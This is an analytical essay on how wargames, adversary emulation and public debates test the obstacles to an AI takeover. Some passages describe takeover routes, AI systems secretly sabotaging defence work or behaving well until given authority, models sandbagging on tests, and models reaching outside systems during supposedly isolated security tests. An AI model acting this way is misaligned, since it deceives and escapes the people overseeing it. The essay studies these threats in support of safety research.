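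But nobody played the AI. RAND had written the crisis in advance, so the agents could not respond to the officials' decisions. Participants proposed counterattacks ranging from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and no opponent tried to get round them. The exercise therefore tested the human response, as RAND intended, but not the adversary's ingenuity.

Many participants in the exercise thought that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI because it had already spread so widely, but that spread was part of the scenario they were given. Someone who quotes this finding as evidence that an AI would win is treating a starting assumption as a result. A sceptic would make a similar mistake by taking a successful response in such an exercise as proof that people could contain a real AI.

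*Intelligence Rising*, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge helped to develop, gives players more freedom, but they play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. Players running companies often stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally. In many games, players stole one another's AI models, and the side losing the race often turned to military force to stop the winner from using its AI.

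For a study of takeover, these findings are mainly about the defenders. The games suggest that cooperation is hard to achieve and that agreements are easy to cheat on, which weakens the common assumption that people would cooperate to stop a takeover. The evidence is limited because it consists of what the three lead facilitators recalled in structured interviews, and they had their own views about AI risk. The facilitators also noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other, so playing a machine with unfamiliar goals must be much harder.

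The AI Futures Project used about 25 tabletop exercises in preparing its *AI 2027* scenario. In these exercises, one participant plays the AI systems and is free to lie, make alliances or wait, while others play the American president, the Chinese leadership or the head of an AI company. The exercises can reveal routes to takeover that a lone author would have missed, and responses from defenders that the author would not have expected.

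A human player still can't play an AI much more capable than a human. If the adversary specification grants the AI superhuman planning, for example, the umpire has to decide what a better planner would have achieved, and much of the result then depends on the umpire's judgement. The player also gets only a few hours, whereas a real system might have months and thousands of copies of itself. As with a red team, the player's failure to find a workable plan is therefore weak evidence that such a system would fail too.

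### Letting an AI model play

Another option is to have an AI model choose the adversary's moves. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game about an Arctic crisis that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran this way in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which was already an old model. It played Russia rather than an AI out of human control, so the game tested whether a model could imitate a familiar kind of opponent.

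The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in waters where Norway had exclusive economic rights. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, complained to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. This divided the allies. Some wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. The model had responded to an obstacle by attacking the alliance's unity, the kind of indirect move that an analyst listing military obstacles would miss.

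Experts on Russia thought the model was too calm and too well organised. It never made a nuclear threat, and its plans never suffered from the delays, corruption and bad information that hamper real governments. Wolfe attributes some of this to the instructions, which penalised escalation and included little about the leader's personality. The model also made plain mistakes, such as offering Poland good terms on liquefied natural gas that Russia doesn't sell there. A gamemaster checked its moves only for obvious errors and impossibilities.

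A model playing the opponent could mislead an analyst in either direction. It may make a plan look easier than it is if it never faces delays, and it may pass over the boldest routes if its instructions reward caution. Those instructions in effect specify the adversary, so readers of the results need to see them.

A game that League and Dawson reported in September 2026 shows how much one line of such a specification can matter. AI models played both sides in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. In the first version, the models set their own aims and found ways to avoid war. They did so again when the analysts gave one side, Red, extra nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. In an earlier study by Kenneth Payne, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations.

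League and Dawson suspect that the goal made the difference, but they ran each version only a few times. Their game also let players invent moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, changing the goals and the type of moves separately. Their result suggests that if a model playing the AI in a takeover exercise doesn't look for a way past the obstacles, the organisers should check whether they gave it a reason to.

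Running the game more often solves only part of the problem, because every copy of a model shares the same biases. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. In their Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game. It seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to its opponent. A model playing a rogue AI could do the same with the many takeover stories in its training data, so a hundred games that ended in the same takeover might only be repeating one familiar story. One way to check is to change the obstacles between games and see whether the model changes its plan.

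## What can adversary emulation test, and where does it stop?

In adversary emulation, testers attack a real system, such as a bank's computer network or a guarded power plant, the way a particular kind of attacker would, under rules that limit the damage. The test shows whether the system stops the attack, so nobody has to rule on whether a move would work, as they would in a wargame. A wargame could not have settled whether a torpedo would run in water as shallow as Pearl Harbor's, for example, because somebody had to drop one to find out. But testers have much less freedom than wargame players. They cannot commit crimes or spend years preparing, and they mostly copy attackers whom somebody has already observed.

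### A catalogue of attackers' habits

Testers who imitate computer attackers often start from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains that the catalogue grew out of exercises on a closely monitored part of MITRE's own network, where one team imitated known attackers while another tried to detect them. Both teams needed the same list of behaviours to measure how well the defenders were doing. MITRE drew up the first version in 2013 and published it in 2015 with 96 techniques.

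The catalogue has several levels. A *tactic* is a short-term goal, such as obtaining passwords. A *technique* is a way to achieve that goal, and a *procedure* is the exact way a particular attacker did it. Separating these levels makes workarounds easier to notice. For example, a defender who watches for one command that reveals a computer's network settings might believe that this covers the technique, but an attacker can get the same details with a different command. Strom and colleagues warn that the catalogue isn't a checklist and that covering every technique is unrealistic.

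To show how testers could use it, MITRE wrote sample plans for imitating particular groups. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* describes how staff chose a group, read the public reports about it and listed what its tools could do. They also looked for other ways to produce the same behaviour, so testers could follow the group's habits without copying every keystroke. Few public reports describe how attackers combine their techniques, so the staff filled that gap from their experience of red teaming, which makes even a careful imitation partly guesswork.

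### From threat intelligence to repair

The European Central Bank, or ECB, and the EU's national central banks developed a testing scheme for financial firms called TIBER-EU, first published in 2018. EU law now requires some firms to undergo tests of this kind at least every three years, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the cycle:

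1. *Preparation* takes up to six months. A few people at the firm, called the control team, list the functions the firm cannot do without and choose "flags" for the testers to reach. They keep the test secret from the firm's own defenders.
2. *Threat intelligence* takes four to six weeks. An outside company studies who might attack the firm and what they could learn about it, and proposes scenarios. The control team selects at least three.
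3. *Testing* lasts at least twelve weeks. The testers write a plan based on the scenarios and try to reach the flags on the firm's live systems, recording everything they do.
4. *Comparing records* takes up to ten weeks. The defenders learn that there was a test and write down what they noticed at each step. Both teams then go through the attack together and discuss what the testers could have done with more time.
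5. *Repair* begins with a plan to fix the weaknesses, which the firm writes within about eight weeks.

Under the framework, testers who meet an obstacle on their planned route should be creative and find another way to the flag, as a skilled attacker would. But their contracts forbid them to threaten, bribe or blackmail employees, so the test cannot show whether those methods would succeed.

Real attackers may have months to prepare and no scruples. To compensate, the control team can give stuck testers a *leg-up*, such as access to an internal network, as long as somebody records it. The testers can then find out whether the next defence works instead of spending all twelve weeks on the first. This helps to measure the chance of getting past a later obstacle given success at the earlier ones, which is what makes staged estimates so difficult.

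The measurement will probably be too low, though. In the earlier example of an AI system that might be strong or weak, beating the first obstacle raised its chance of beating the second from 30% to 70%. If somebody had let it past the first, that chance would have stayed at 30%.

The weaknesses that testers find are often mundane. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests of British financial firms under a similar scheme. Testers exploited out-of-date software, weak passwords, passwords kept in spreadsheets, and help desks that did little to check who was asking for help. They recorded 469 successful tactics, but we can't calculate a success rate without the number of failures. The results suggest that an adversary can get past professional defenders without being brilliant.

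The Bank also warns that a quick fix can leave the underlying weakness in place. The amateur cryptographer made this mistake by repairing only the flaw that the last attack had used. The Bank advises firms to check that a repair has reduced the risk before they consider the problem solved.

### The attacker on paper

US nuclear power plants must be able to defend against a *design basis threat*, a legally binding adversary specification that describes the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the plants with *force-on-force* exercises, in which a mock attacking force tries to "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool.

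The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how these exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors walked around the site, talked through possible attacks using a model of it and looked for weak points. They wrote the scenarios with help from members of US Special Operations Command. During the mock attack, one group of guards fought the attackers with simulated weapons while the normal guards kept protecting the plant.

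The NRC held 33 exercises in 2025, including some at a fuel facility. It rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal. The marginal rating means that the guards saved enough equipment to prevent a disaster, but only after the attackers had "destroyed" some of it. The details are secret because they would help real attackers, so outsiders cannot judge how hard it was for the guards to win.

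Earlier results were much worse. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants and mock attackers had won at 27 of them, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC. His colleague Lochbaum, in *Fission Stories #151*, makes the fair point that an occasional win for the attackers shows the test is worth holding, because if the guards always won, one might suspect that the attackers never had a chance.

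The government's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had that suspicion. In 2003 it criticised the exercises for giving plants advance warning. CBS News reported that the GAO had found plants often had as many as 80% more guards on duty than usual on the night of a mock attack, and that the attackers often had no training in terrorist methods.

Critics worried even more about the specification, the design basis threat, which the Congressional Research Service (2008) called a fundamental concern of theirs. The same report noted that a 2005 law made the NRC consider twelve factors when revising it, including attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant works. The NRC had already increased the assumed number of attackers after September 11, 2001. The GAO (2006) found the NRC's process "generally logical and well-defined" because staff based their recommendations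 on what terrorists had shown they could do. But it also wanted the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for their decisions, and the threat assessment staff to finish their first assessment before anyone asked the industry for its views. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian went further and accused the industry of inappropriate influence.

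It is reasonable to ask what a company can afford to defend against, but if the answer influences the assessment of what attackers can do, the attacker on paper becomes weaker and every later exercise looks more reassuring. It would be more honest to describe the full threat and then say which part of it the plant doesn't have to stop. Lyman points out that the NRC has never required nuclear plants to defend themselves against attacks by jets or drones. No private guard force could be expected to shoot down an airliner, but passing an exercise doesn't show that a plant is safe from one.

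Relying on what terrorists have already done has a similar weakness, since before September 2001 it would have given little reason to include hijacked airliners used as missiles. Real attackers misjudge defenders too. According to the 9/11 Commission, Al Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it partly because it wrongly believed the airspace was protected.

### Who should run the test?

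In April 2026 the NRC decided that the plants' operators will run the exercises themselves while it observes, a change due to take full effect after 2028. The NRC official Jeremy Groom argues in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that operators know their plants better than the NRC does and will make the scenarios more realistic. The NRC will still choose the targets and says it will keep its authority to review and approve scenarios.

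Lyman recalls that the industry proposed much the same thing before September 2001, and objects that it offered too many chances to tilt the exercise in the guards' favour. Groom is probably right about what operators know, but the NRC could require them to share that knowledge with an independent attacking force.

The NRC will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". Groom hopes this will make both sides think less about winning and more about learning. The idea is reasonable, since TIBER-EU doesn't use pass or fail either. But European tests normally use outside testers, and a public authority always monitors them. If the NRC drops the labels and hands over the exercises, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether security is getting better or worse.

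In June 2026 the NRC also proposed changing the security rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the existing rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". Either way, narrowing the definition of a successful attack would make it easier for guards to succeed against the same attackers.

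### Attempting the obstacle itself

People can sometimes test an obstacle without a known attacker to copy. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country would need secret information to design a nuclear weapon. The laboratory gave the job to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. They had no access to secrets and worked from published sources. When they needed an experimental result, they described the experiment in writing, and the laboratory's specialists told them what it would probably have shown.

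The project ended in 1967, about three years after it began. The specialists concluded that the physicists had produced a credible design.

A handful of capable physicists got past secrecy, which had looked like a serious obstacle. One success was enough to show that this was possible, whereas a failure would have shown much less. The experiment left other obstacles untested, since the physicists never had to obtain nuclear material, build anything or hide their work from foreign governments. It therefore doesn't prove that any country could easily acquire the bomb.

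Researchers could similarly test some of the obstacles to an AI takeover, using harmless substitutes. If a sceptic doubts that a system without a body could direct human workers, for example, researchers could ask someone to run a small business for a month using only text messages. This would provide evidence about whether someone can direct workers by text alone, though not about whether an AI system could run an economy.

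### Red-teaming an AI model

AI companies mainly use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model behave badly, for instance by persuading it to give dangerous advice. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) argues that this work often lacks a realistic threat model. It draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on the older kind used in computer security. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage that normally comes before a security test, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Companies may do more than they publish, so the review is better evidence about published research than about what companies do in practice.

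Testing a model by itself can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Testers may exaggerate the danger if they persuade a model to reveal something that anyone could find with a web search. They may also feel reassured when the model resists everything they try, even though an attacker could go through the ordinary software around it. Sinha and colleagues point out that real attackers take the easiest path, whether the weakness is in the AI or in something else.

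They propose borrowing from computer security. Testers would write down the attacker's goals, resources and methods before they start, agree on rules with the organisation they are testing, and attack the whole system. They would also report weaknesses through an established procedure, so that other developers could fix the same problem. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want the questioning to start earlier, when an organisation is still deciding whether to build the system, and to continue until the system is retired. They would still test the model, but would also review the system around it, including the people who use and run it.

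A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a small change, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. This partly supports people who object that AI differs too much from ordinary software, and that imposing the habits of computer security would hold back a young field. The difference justifies changing what happens after a test, but it gives testers little reason to leave the attacker undefined.

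Adversary emulation is harder when the AI system is itself the adversary. Sinha and colleagues want threat models to rest on evidence about real attackers. This makes sense for criminals who misuse a model, but there is very little such evidence about AI systems trying to take power. They suggest comparing such a system to an insider threat, meaning an employee who betrays their organisation. This seems a better starting point than an outside attacker because the system already has legitimate access. They also allow speculative threat models, as long as the testers state them clearly and stick to them.

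### Where imitation stops

Any catalogue of known behaviour lags behind the attackers. ATT&CK originally concentrated on information theft, and MITRE added a category for attacks that disrupt or destroy systems only in 2019, after they had become a serious problem. According to Strom and colleagues, victims never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover, so the catalogue is incomplete even about the past. The ECB partly allows for this by letting one of the three scenarios use methods that experts expect but nobody has seen yet, though these are still limited to what human experts can think of.

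Human testers can at best establish a lower bound on what a more capable adversary could do. If the adversary can do everything the testers can, a successful attack by the testers proves that the adversary also has a way through. A failed attack doesn't rule out routes that only the adversary could find or carry out.

Even the lower bound fails if the testers have an advantage the adversary lacks. A human tester can carry a laptop into an office, which an AI system cannot do without a robot or a helper. Testers also know they won't go to prison or lose their only chance if they are caught, so they may take risks that a cautious adversary would avoid. If the testers were given access as a leg-up, the route they found counts only if the adversary could have got that access by itself.

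Letting AI models do the testing would narrow the gap between testers and adversary, but it has dangers. In 2026, several developers' models reached real outside systems during security tests that the organisers had thought were isolated, as Anthropic reported of its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Organisers need to check isolation before they rely on it, as they would any other obstacle. A model that wanted to take power would also have a reason to do badly on the test. As a partial check, organisers can include some weaknesses they already know about and see whether the model reports them, although a model that recognised the trick could report only those.

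## How have obstacle arguments fared in debates about AI takeover?

Nobody can test a whole AI takeover, so people have mostly argued about it in reports, essays and comment threads. Sceptics raise three kinds of obstacle. *Physical* obstacles come from the laws of nature or from quantities, such as how many people there are or how long an experiment takes, and may last for ever. *Institutional* obstacles come from what people and organisations choose to do, such as refusing to let a machine own property, and last only while people maintain them. Obstacles of *present ability* come from what AI systems cannot yet do, and disappear when somebody trains a good enough model.

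### RAND looks for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a scientist who worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it by looking for such a scenario. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

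RAND examined three ways AI might cause human extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the study a wargame, but nobody played the AI or the people resisting it.

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI system could launch them all, there would be too few to kill everyone directly or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

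*Disease.* A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of the outbreak. The AI would have to reach them afterwards, when the power stations and data centres it depended on had probably stopped working. The team could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

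*Heating the planet.* Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But industry can make gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI system would have to organise their manufacture on a huge scale and hide it from international monitoring. According to The Sociable, the report called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said AI's role was unclear.

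Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for AI to bring about, though not impossible. Even a very difficult scenario is enough to refute the hypothesis, which said that no such scenario exists, though readers could easily mistake this conclusion for support. The RAND team deserves credit for naming their obstacle, which was the number and spread of human beings, looking for ways round it, and reporting the one that seemed to work.

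They also concluded that an AI system would need four things, and that without any one of them it would fail:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's argument can apply to every route to extinction at once because it concerns steps they all share. It lists four things an AI system would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of physical systems, the ability to persuade and deceive, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps by accident. A takeover requires only two of them, because an AI system that wants power does not need to want extinction, and if people survive, they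 can go on maintaining it. A system that is good enough at persuasion might also get control of physical systems from the people who already have it.

### Killing people or controlling them

Critics of the study made both of these complaints, asking why an advanced AI system would restrict itself to the three methods RAND had thought of, and why it would need to kill everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. When German bombers attacked Rotterdam in May 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction, if it wanted to, by any method and over any length of time.

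RAND considered three nuclear routes: a government might give AI a part in its launch decisions, AI might deceive the officials who make those decisions, or AI might take over the nuclear systems itself. The critics also said that the report treated two of the three as serious risks and dismissed them only because a nuclear winter would leave survivors. That is a good reason not to call them extinction risks, but it offers little reassurance about takeover, because a credible threat of nuclear war might be enough to make a government obey.

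Defenders of the study replied that RAND had deliberately considered only extinction. They added that even a brilliant machine has a limited set of tools, and that critics who think it has others should describe one.

The reply about scope is right, and it also limits what anyone can conclude from the study. A search only for ways to kill everyone has almost no chance of finding a way to control everyone, so d in the formula for a failed search is close to zero for routes to control. RAND's difficulty in finding a route to extinction should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of the chance of takeover.

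The demand for an example is fair too. RAND's list of three methods is incomplete, since an AI system is not restricted to them, but that does not show that any other method would work. The critics sketched some others, such as shaping what people read and believe, or stealing money and using it to hire people. Each has its own obstacles, which nobody in the exchange examined.

The bombing of Rotterdam is a weaker example than it looks, because the German army had already overrun much of the Netherlands and was threatening to bomb other cities. Britain, which no German army had reached, did not surrender even though German bombers killed more than 40,000 civilians there in the following months. The comparison does show that conquest can require very few deaths. But those deaths led to surrender because an army was behind them, and an AI system would need a substitute for that army.

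### Who would build the defences?

The best-known takeover scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races against China and builds AI systems that only appear to share human goals. The systems win the trust of American leaders and reach an agreement with China's AI systems. In 2030, the AI system that results from this agreement kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

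In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, published a criticism of this ending. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, reprinted it with his answers in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agrees with several of Buterin's points but not with the main one.

Buterin accepted the scenario's dates for the sake of argument but objected that it gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else stays roughly where they were. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argued that people in such a world would also have much better protection against disease. He estimated that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, instant warning of infection by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission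 about eighteenfold, which he thought would stop even measles from spreading. He also argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings.

He made similar arguments about two other routes. Attackers can use AI to find flaws in software, but developers can use it to find them before release. If a hundred million superintelligent copies cannot write secure code, he wrote, perhaps superintelligence is less powerful than it is in the scenario. A person facing a superhumanly persuasive machine could have a slightly less capable one on their side to check what the first one told them. These defences could deter an attack without guaranteeing a human victory, because an AI system that already held a powerful position might be unwilling to risk it on an attack that could partly fail.

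Buterin said his defences would work only if the leading AI did not control everyone's physical security, could not disable every defence by hacking, and did not control what people believe so completely that they saw no need to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo answered that the conditions would not hold, because the defences would come from the same AI systems. In the scenario, nobody ever learns how to make an advanced AI system loyal, and the leading companies absorb or outcompete their rivals, so there is no trustworthy second-best AI to install the filters or check the propaganda. The leading systems could appear to work on defence while neglecting the projects that would stop them. Abram Demski made the same point in the discussion, adding that AI companies train their systems with similar methods and data, so having more companies might not help much.

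This reply is strong because it works against every defence on Buterin's list, but it requires the AI systems to sabotage the work without anyone noticing. Tom Davidson, another participant, looked for ways to catch them. Human experts could list the fifty defences they found most promising and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious, and developers could train the system to stop holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what counted as suspicious. He compared the problem to public oversight of OpenAI, where outside experts could easily list reforms the company has not adopted, but this would not persuade most people that it has bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden thought that a few worried employees would achieve little, but that an entire company insisting on better defences might achieve a good deal.

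Davidson also questioned whether the AI systems would stay united. If several distrusted one another, one might report the rest for a reward. Finnveden agreed that people should try to offer such deals, but doubted that they would offer enough to tempt a system that wanted a large share of the world's resources. Another commenter thought the deals would be worthless because people couldn't make a superintelligent system keep its side of the bargain.

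Defenders face obstacles too, and Buterin had left out some of them. Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI keeps pace with harmful AI, nobody had already built a system to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. One missing product does not prove much, but it illustrates that people do not automatically build every defence they can.

Both sides revised their positions during the exchange. Kokotajlo admitted that a real conflict would probably be "more like a messy war" than the clean strike in the scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple to save words. He agreed that defenders would have a better chance if AI developed more slowly. He also accepted that a rival, trustworthy AI could foil any particular attack, though he feared that one six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson thought six months would hardly matter, because building factories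 and robots at scale takes years. By the end, the argument had shifted from viruses and air filters to whether people would have any powerful AI system that they could trust and that was independent of the ones they feared.

### Plans that take years

Other sceptics have focused on how long research and manufacturing take. Takeover scenarios often have an AI system make decades of scientific progress in months and use it to build new weapons. The sceptics reply that researchers now publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago, yet science has not obviously sped up. They add that AlphaZero, an AI program, learned to play Go at a superhuman level in about a day by playing against itself, but discovering how a cell works requires experiments, and someone then has to build a factory to make the weapons. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from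 its initial design to full production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and equip.

Defenders of the scenarios looked for ways around the obstacles. A system that understood the problem better might need fewer experiments, just as video game speedrunners finish much faster than ordinary good players. Accurate simulations could replace some laboratory work. And if a dozen technologies would each give an AI system a decisive advantage, it needs only one that it can develop quickly.

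One defender estimated that it would take between a day and five years to get from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots, and guessed that a sceptic would say three to ten years. Those ranges overlap, so the two sides may have disagreed less about how long it would take than about how to describe the timeline.

Much of the fifteen years spent on the fighter and the carrier went on budgets, contracts and political arguments, which a determined organisation can shorten. The United States, for example, built an atomic bomb in about three years during the Second World War. Physical processes such as cooling metal and growing cells still take time, but nobody in the debate separated these delays from the organisational ones. Doing so would give a better estimate of how far intelligence could speed things up.

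Even a real delay protects people only if they use it. An AI system that needed five years to build a weapon would have to avoid suspicion for five years, which would be much harder if people were watching it than if they had already decided to trust it.

The sceptics' third obstacle, after slow science and slow manufacturing, was the difficulty of mass manipulation. They argued that Napoleon and Hitler won followers through their presence and achievements, which a voice from a computer would lack. If the AI used a human front man, it would depend on him, and a government could freeze its bank accounts. The other side answered that many people in history have ruled through someone else, that people already become attached to chatbots, and that AI systems learn about humans from the whole internet and from conversations with millions of users.

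Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that Hitler could exploit a national humiliation that Germans already felt, but that no orator could have convinced them that paperclips were the only thing worth making. (AI safety researchers often use making only paperclips as an example of a strange goal an AI system might have.) The claim is probably true, but it rules out only plans that need people to share the system's ultimate goal, and employees usually work for companies whose ultimate goals they do not share.

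### Taking the science fiction out

Nintil complains that writers on AI risk tend to assert that the machine would win without explaining how. When they do explain, they often rely on microscopic robots, an AI system that rapidly redesigns itself, or the power to talk anyone into anything. A reader who finds all three implausible will also reject the conclusion.

The essay therefore assumes that no revolutionary science is left to discover, that the system can improve itself only a little, and that it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. The system's remaining advantages are speed, memory and planning. To show why these could be enough, the essay describes an imaginary company the size of Google whose staff can read one another's minds, remember everything they want to and think a hundred times faster than normal. Given enough time and bad intentions, such a company could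 threaten humanity using only technology that a modern engineer would recognise.

This answers an obstacle argument better than a vivid story about nanotechnology does, because it still holds if sceptics show that the nanotechnology is physically impossible.

Some writers hold that people can no more foresee a superintelligent system's plan than someone in the tenth century could have foreseen air conditioning. Nintil replies that people today know most of the relevant physics, which people in the tenth century did not. The laws of physics set the firmest limits on what any system can do, and within those limits people can list the main things it would try, such as getting resources and protecting itself. The essay makes an exception for software, where a computer follows exact rules and one overlooked flaw can compromise a system that everyone thought was safe.

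One obstacle in the essay received scrutiny that most obstacles never get. Nintil argued that an AI system could not spread itself across the internet, because advanced models are too large for ordinary computers and would run too slowly if split among many of them. Reviewers of a draft disagreed. One cited a simulation in which training a large model across distant cities took only 1.3 to 3.5 times as long, and others mentioned ways of making models smaller. Nintil printed the objections next to the original claim. It still thought that the obstacle would hold for household computers, provided that the large data centres were secure, but conceded that it could fail if models shrank enough. The claim was originally about physical size, but it now depends on the security of a few companies and the progress of research on smaller models.

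### Does intelligence bring power?

All these arguments assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would be powerful. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) questions that assumption. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, because of what other people have discovered and built and how well people now cooperate. An AI system somewhat cleverer than a human therefore couldn't match what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

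She adds that access to what society has built depends on money, rights, allies and reputation, which people might not give to AI systems. An AI system's earnings would normally go to its owner, and employers might prefer a human with good software to an AI system they could not trust. Intelligence alone also does not seem to bring people much power. According to Grace, someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence.

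Large numbers of AI systems could work around many of these obstacles. Grace's argument is about one system, or a few. Karnofsky's scenario, described in the first section, has several hundred million copies, each about as capable as a human professional, which together form a society of their own. Grace acknowledges that AI systems together as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over, but says that a group only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not. People could measure how much thinking AI systems do and how much of it they devote to gaining power.

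Her comparison with corporations is harder to answer. Corporations pursue goals that do not match the public's and can do things that no individual could, yet they have not taken over the world. She asks why the usual argument for AI risk, if it is sound, does not apply to them. The imaginary company in Nintil's essay suggests a reason. Real corporations consist of people who misunderstand one another, resign, go home at night and sometimes report their employers to the police. Copies of an AI system might have few of these weaknesses. But then the argument for AI risk depends on AI systems lacking these weaknesses, and anyone who makes it has to show that they would.

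Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make a fuller case for institutional obstacles in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes could kill people. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a highly capable system can do little damage if nobody gives it authority over anything important. People would normally want to see it perform reliably in less important jobs before giving it that authority.

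An AI system could get round this by behaving well until it had the authority, as happens in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this possibility as an engineering problem that developers can work on. They also recommend limiting what any system is allowed to do, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it, so that safety does not depend on its good character. These are sensible defences against a system that is biding its time, but they would fail if competing companies decided they were too expensive, even if the adversary did nothing. Institutional obstacles in general have this weakness, because although they can block many routes to takeover at once, people may remove them.

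### The same list, read the other way

For each gap Grace finds in the argument for AI risk, she describes how the world might look if that gap mattered. In one description, AI systems are everywhere, but they own nothing and everyone is suspicious of them. One respondent suggested asking what could prevent each of these worlds from coming about, which produces another list of obstacles, this time to a good outcome. That respondent put the risk at about 80%.

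For example, suppose a sceptic lists six independent reasons why AI might not cause a catastrophe, and gives each a 30% chance of being enough to prevent it. A catastrophe happens only if all six fail, so its probability is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. A pessimist then lists six independent things that must all go right to prevent a catastrophe, and gives each a 70% chance. The probability that they all go right is also 0.7⁶, so the probability of a catastrophe is about 88%.

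The sceptic and the pessimist both do the arithmetic correctly, but they start from different assumptions. The sceptic assumes that any one item on the list would save humanity, while the pessimist assumes that humanity needs them all. They could make progress by asking whether each item is sufficient, necessary or neither. Suspicion of AI systems, for example, might prevent a takeover while it lasted, but Grace sees a risk that persuasive systems would convince people that AI systems were an oppressed minority and deserved more power. In that case, suspicion as it stands is neither sufficient nor necessary, because it delays a takeover without ruling it out. The same is true of several of her other obstacles, and she accepts that AI systems might gain power in the long run.

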